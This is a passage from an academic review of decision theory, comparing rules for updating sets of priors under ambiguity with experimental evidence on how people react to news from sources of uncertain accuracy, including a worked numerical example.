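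In *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, Tang (2020) reports that ambiguity averse participants typically valued the bet as they had before the message. If people treat the reliability of the message as a single unknown number, this counts against maxmin choice combined with any rule that selects priors by likelihood. But the experiment cannot distinguish between those rules, because they all predict the same fall in the bet's value. The unchanged value also doesn't show that participants updated in some subtler way, since people who ignored a message they couldn't interpret would have valued the bet the same.

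In *Learning from unknown information sources*, Liang (2020) studied sources that were more often right than wrong but whose accuracy might be either high or low. The standard benchmark treats such a source as having medium accuracy. Participants reacted less than this benchmark predicts to both good and bad news, especially to good news. Liang found the same pattern in stock prices, which responded less to earnings forecasts from analysts with no forecasting record.

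An example shows why the rules have trouble with this pattern. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.6, and a source that reports success or failure is right either 50 or 90 percent of the time, so the benchmark accuracy is 70 percent. A ticket pays $1 if the project succeeds. A person who underreacts prices the ticket below its benchmark value after a report of success and above it after a report of failure.

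| Value of the ticket | After a report of success | After a report of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy of 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Full Bayesian updating | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Maximum likelihood rule | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Cheng's rule with a = 1/2 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Full Bayesian updating reacts too little to good news, because the worst case is then an inaccurate source, and too much to bad news, because the worst case is then an accurate one. Maximum likelihood updating makes the opposite errors. Success was more likely than failure to begin with, so an accurate source is more likely than an inaccurate one to report success, and after such a report the rule keeps only the accuracy of 0.9. An inaccurate source is more likely to report failure, so the rule then keeps only 0.5.

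Cheng's rule underreacts to good news only if a, the weight on the most likely priors, is below 1/2, and to bad news only if a is above 1/2, so no single value of a produces both. A likelihood threshold can produce underreaction to both here only if it lies between about 0.92 and 0.93, and the shortfalls are then a cent or two. Cheng cites Liang's experiment as a reason to let a differ from one event to another.

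That solution works only if success was more likely than failure beforehand. If they were equally likely, every rule that compares likelihoods keeps all the priors, as it does after Shishkin and Ortoleva's messages. The ticket is worth 0.10 after a report of failure, compared with a benchmark of 0.30. If success was less likely than failure, a report of failure is more likely if the source is accurate, so the person keeps the worst-case prior no matter how many others they discard. In both cases, a maxmin bettor must overreact to bad news whatever the value of a.

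Tang's own rule produces too little reaction to both kinds of news. For each state separately, it takes the highest probability that any prior gave the signal in that state, and it uses these maxima in Bayes' rule. In the example, the highest probability of a report of success is 0.9 if the project succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. The ticket is then worth 0.73 after a report of success and 0.45 after a report of failure, as under Suleymanov's rule for a device with two separate accuracies. The rule also leaves the value of Shishkin and Ortoleva's bet unchanged. It does not explain why the shortfall was larger for good news, because with even odds at the start, the ticket is worth 0.64 and 0.36 after the two reports, equally far from the benchmarks of 0.70 and 0.30.

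This rule has the drawback of combining maxima from different priors. In Tang's three-state example, the possible conditional distributions run from (4/9, 4/9, 1/9) to (4/9, 1/9, 4/9), but the rule returns 1/3 for each state, which lies outside that range. The rule is therefore not a classical update rule.

The ordinary maximum likelihood rule gives the same 0.73 and 0.45 if the source's accuracy when the project succeeds is unrelated to its accuracy when it fails. An experimenter would therefore conclude that maximum likelihood explains underreaction to both kinds of news if they allow two accuracies, but not if they assume one. Participants may not reason with a single accuracy even when told that it applies, since Bland and Rosokha's students seem to have held beliefs that did not match the urns they had been shown.

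Other experiments give conflicting results on whether people react differently to good and bad news. Li and Wilde (2021), in *Belief Formation and Belief Updating Under Ambiguity*, found that most people adjusted their beliefs too little, and equally so for good and bad news. Full Bayesian updating combined with maxmin choice predicts that people react too little to good news and too much to bad. Bao, Duffy and Zhu tested this prediction in laboratory markets in *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices* and found the asymmetry. It was strongest when individuals made predictions on their own and weaker when a market set a single price for everyone.

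### Beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity

Most of these tests infer updated beliefs from bets, but bets also depend on attitudes to ambiguity. In the example above, after a report of success, the ticket is worth between 0.60 and 0.93 under full Bayesian updating. A person who keeps every prior but gives weight 3/4 to the worst case and 1/4 to the best values it at 0.68. So does a maxmin bettor who has discarded every accuracy below 0.59. This price alone therefore does not show whether a person has discarded any priors.

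Anyone who assumes maxmin choice may therefore take less cautious choices as a sign that people discarded more priors. The assumption is doubtful for many people. In a 2018 study, Aurélien Baillon and colleagues asked participants to price options on newly listed companies, whose returns had no history, and varied how much information about the returns they received. Participants showed little pessimism, but they did not distinguish sharply enough between likely and unlikely events. In models with sets of priors, this insensitivity measures how wide the set is. With more information, participants moved towards expected utility but still ended well short of it, which suggests that their sets shrank without reaching a single prior. Strict maximum likelihood would often have left only one prior after the first few observations.

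Experimenters can reduce the problem by measuring beliefs separately. *Learning under ambiguity* (2025) varied the number of draws that participants saw, then asked for their updated beliefs and for the known odds they considered as good as an ambiguous bet. Participants' attitudes to ambiguity moved towards neutrality as they saw more draws. In small samples, this change affected their preferences about as much as their departures from Bayes' rule did. A bettor who will pay more for an ambiguous bet after a few draws may therefore have kept the same priors but become less averse to ambiguity.

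Measuring attitudes beforehand may not help either, because it is unclear whether the same attitude governs how people bet and how they respond to news. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, found that signals with several possible interpretations increase departures from Bayes' rule, and that people's responses to them are related to their attitude to uncertain odds, measured through compound risk. Liang, however, found no correlation between participants' reactions to sources of uncertain accuracy and their valuations of bets with uncertain odds. If Liang is right, a person's choices in Ellsberg's original problem do little to predict how cautiously she will treat a report of uncertain accuracy.
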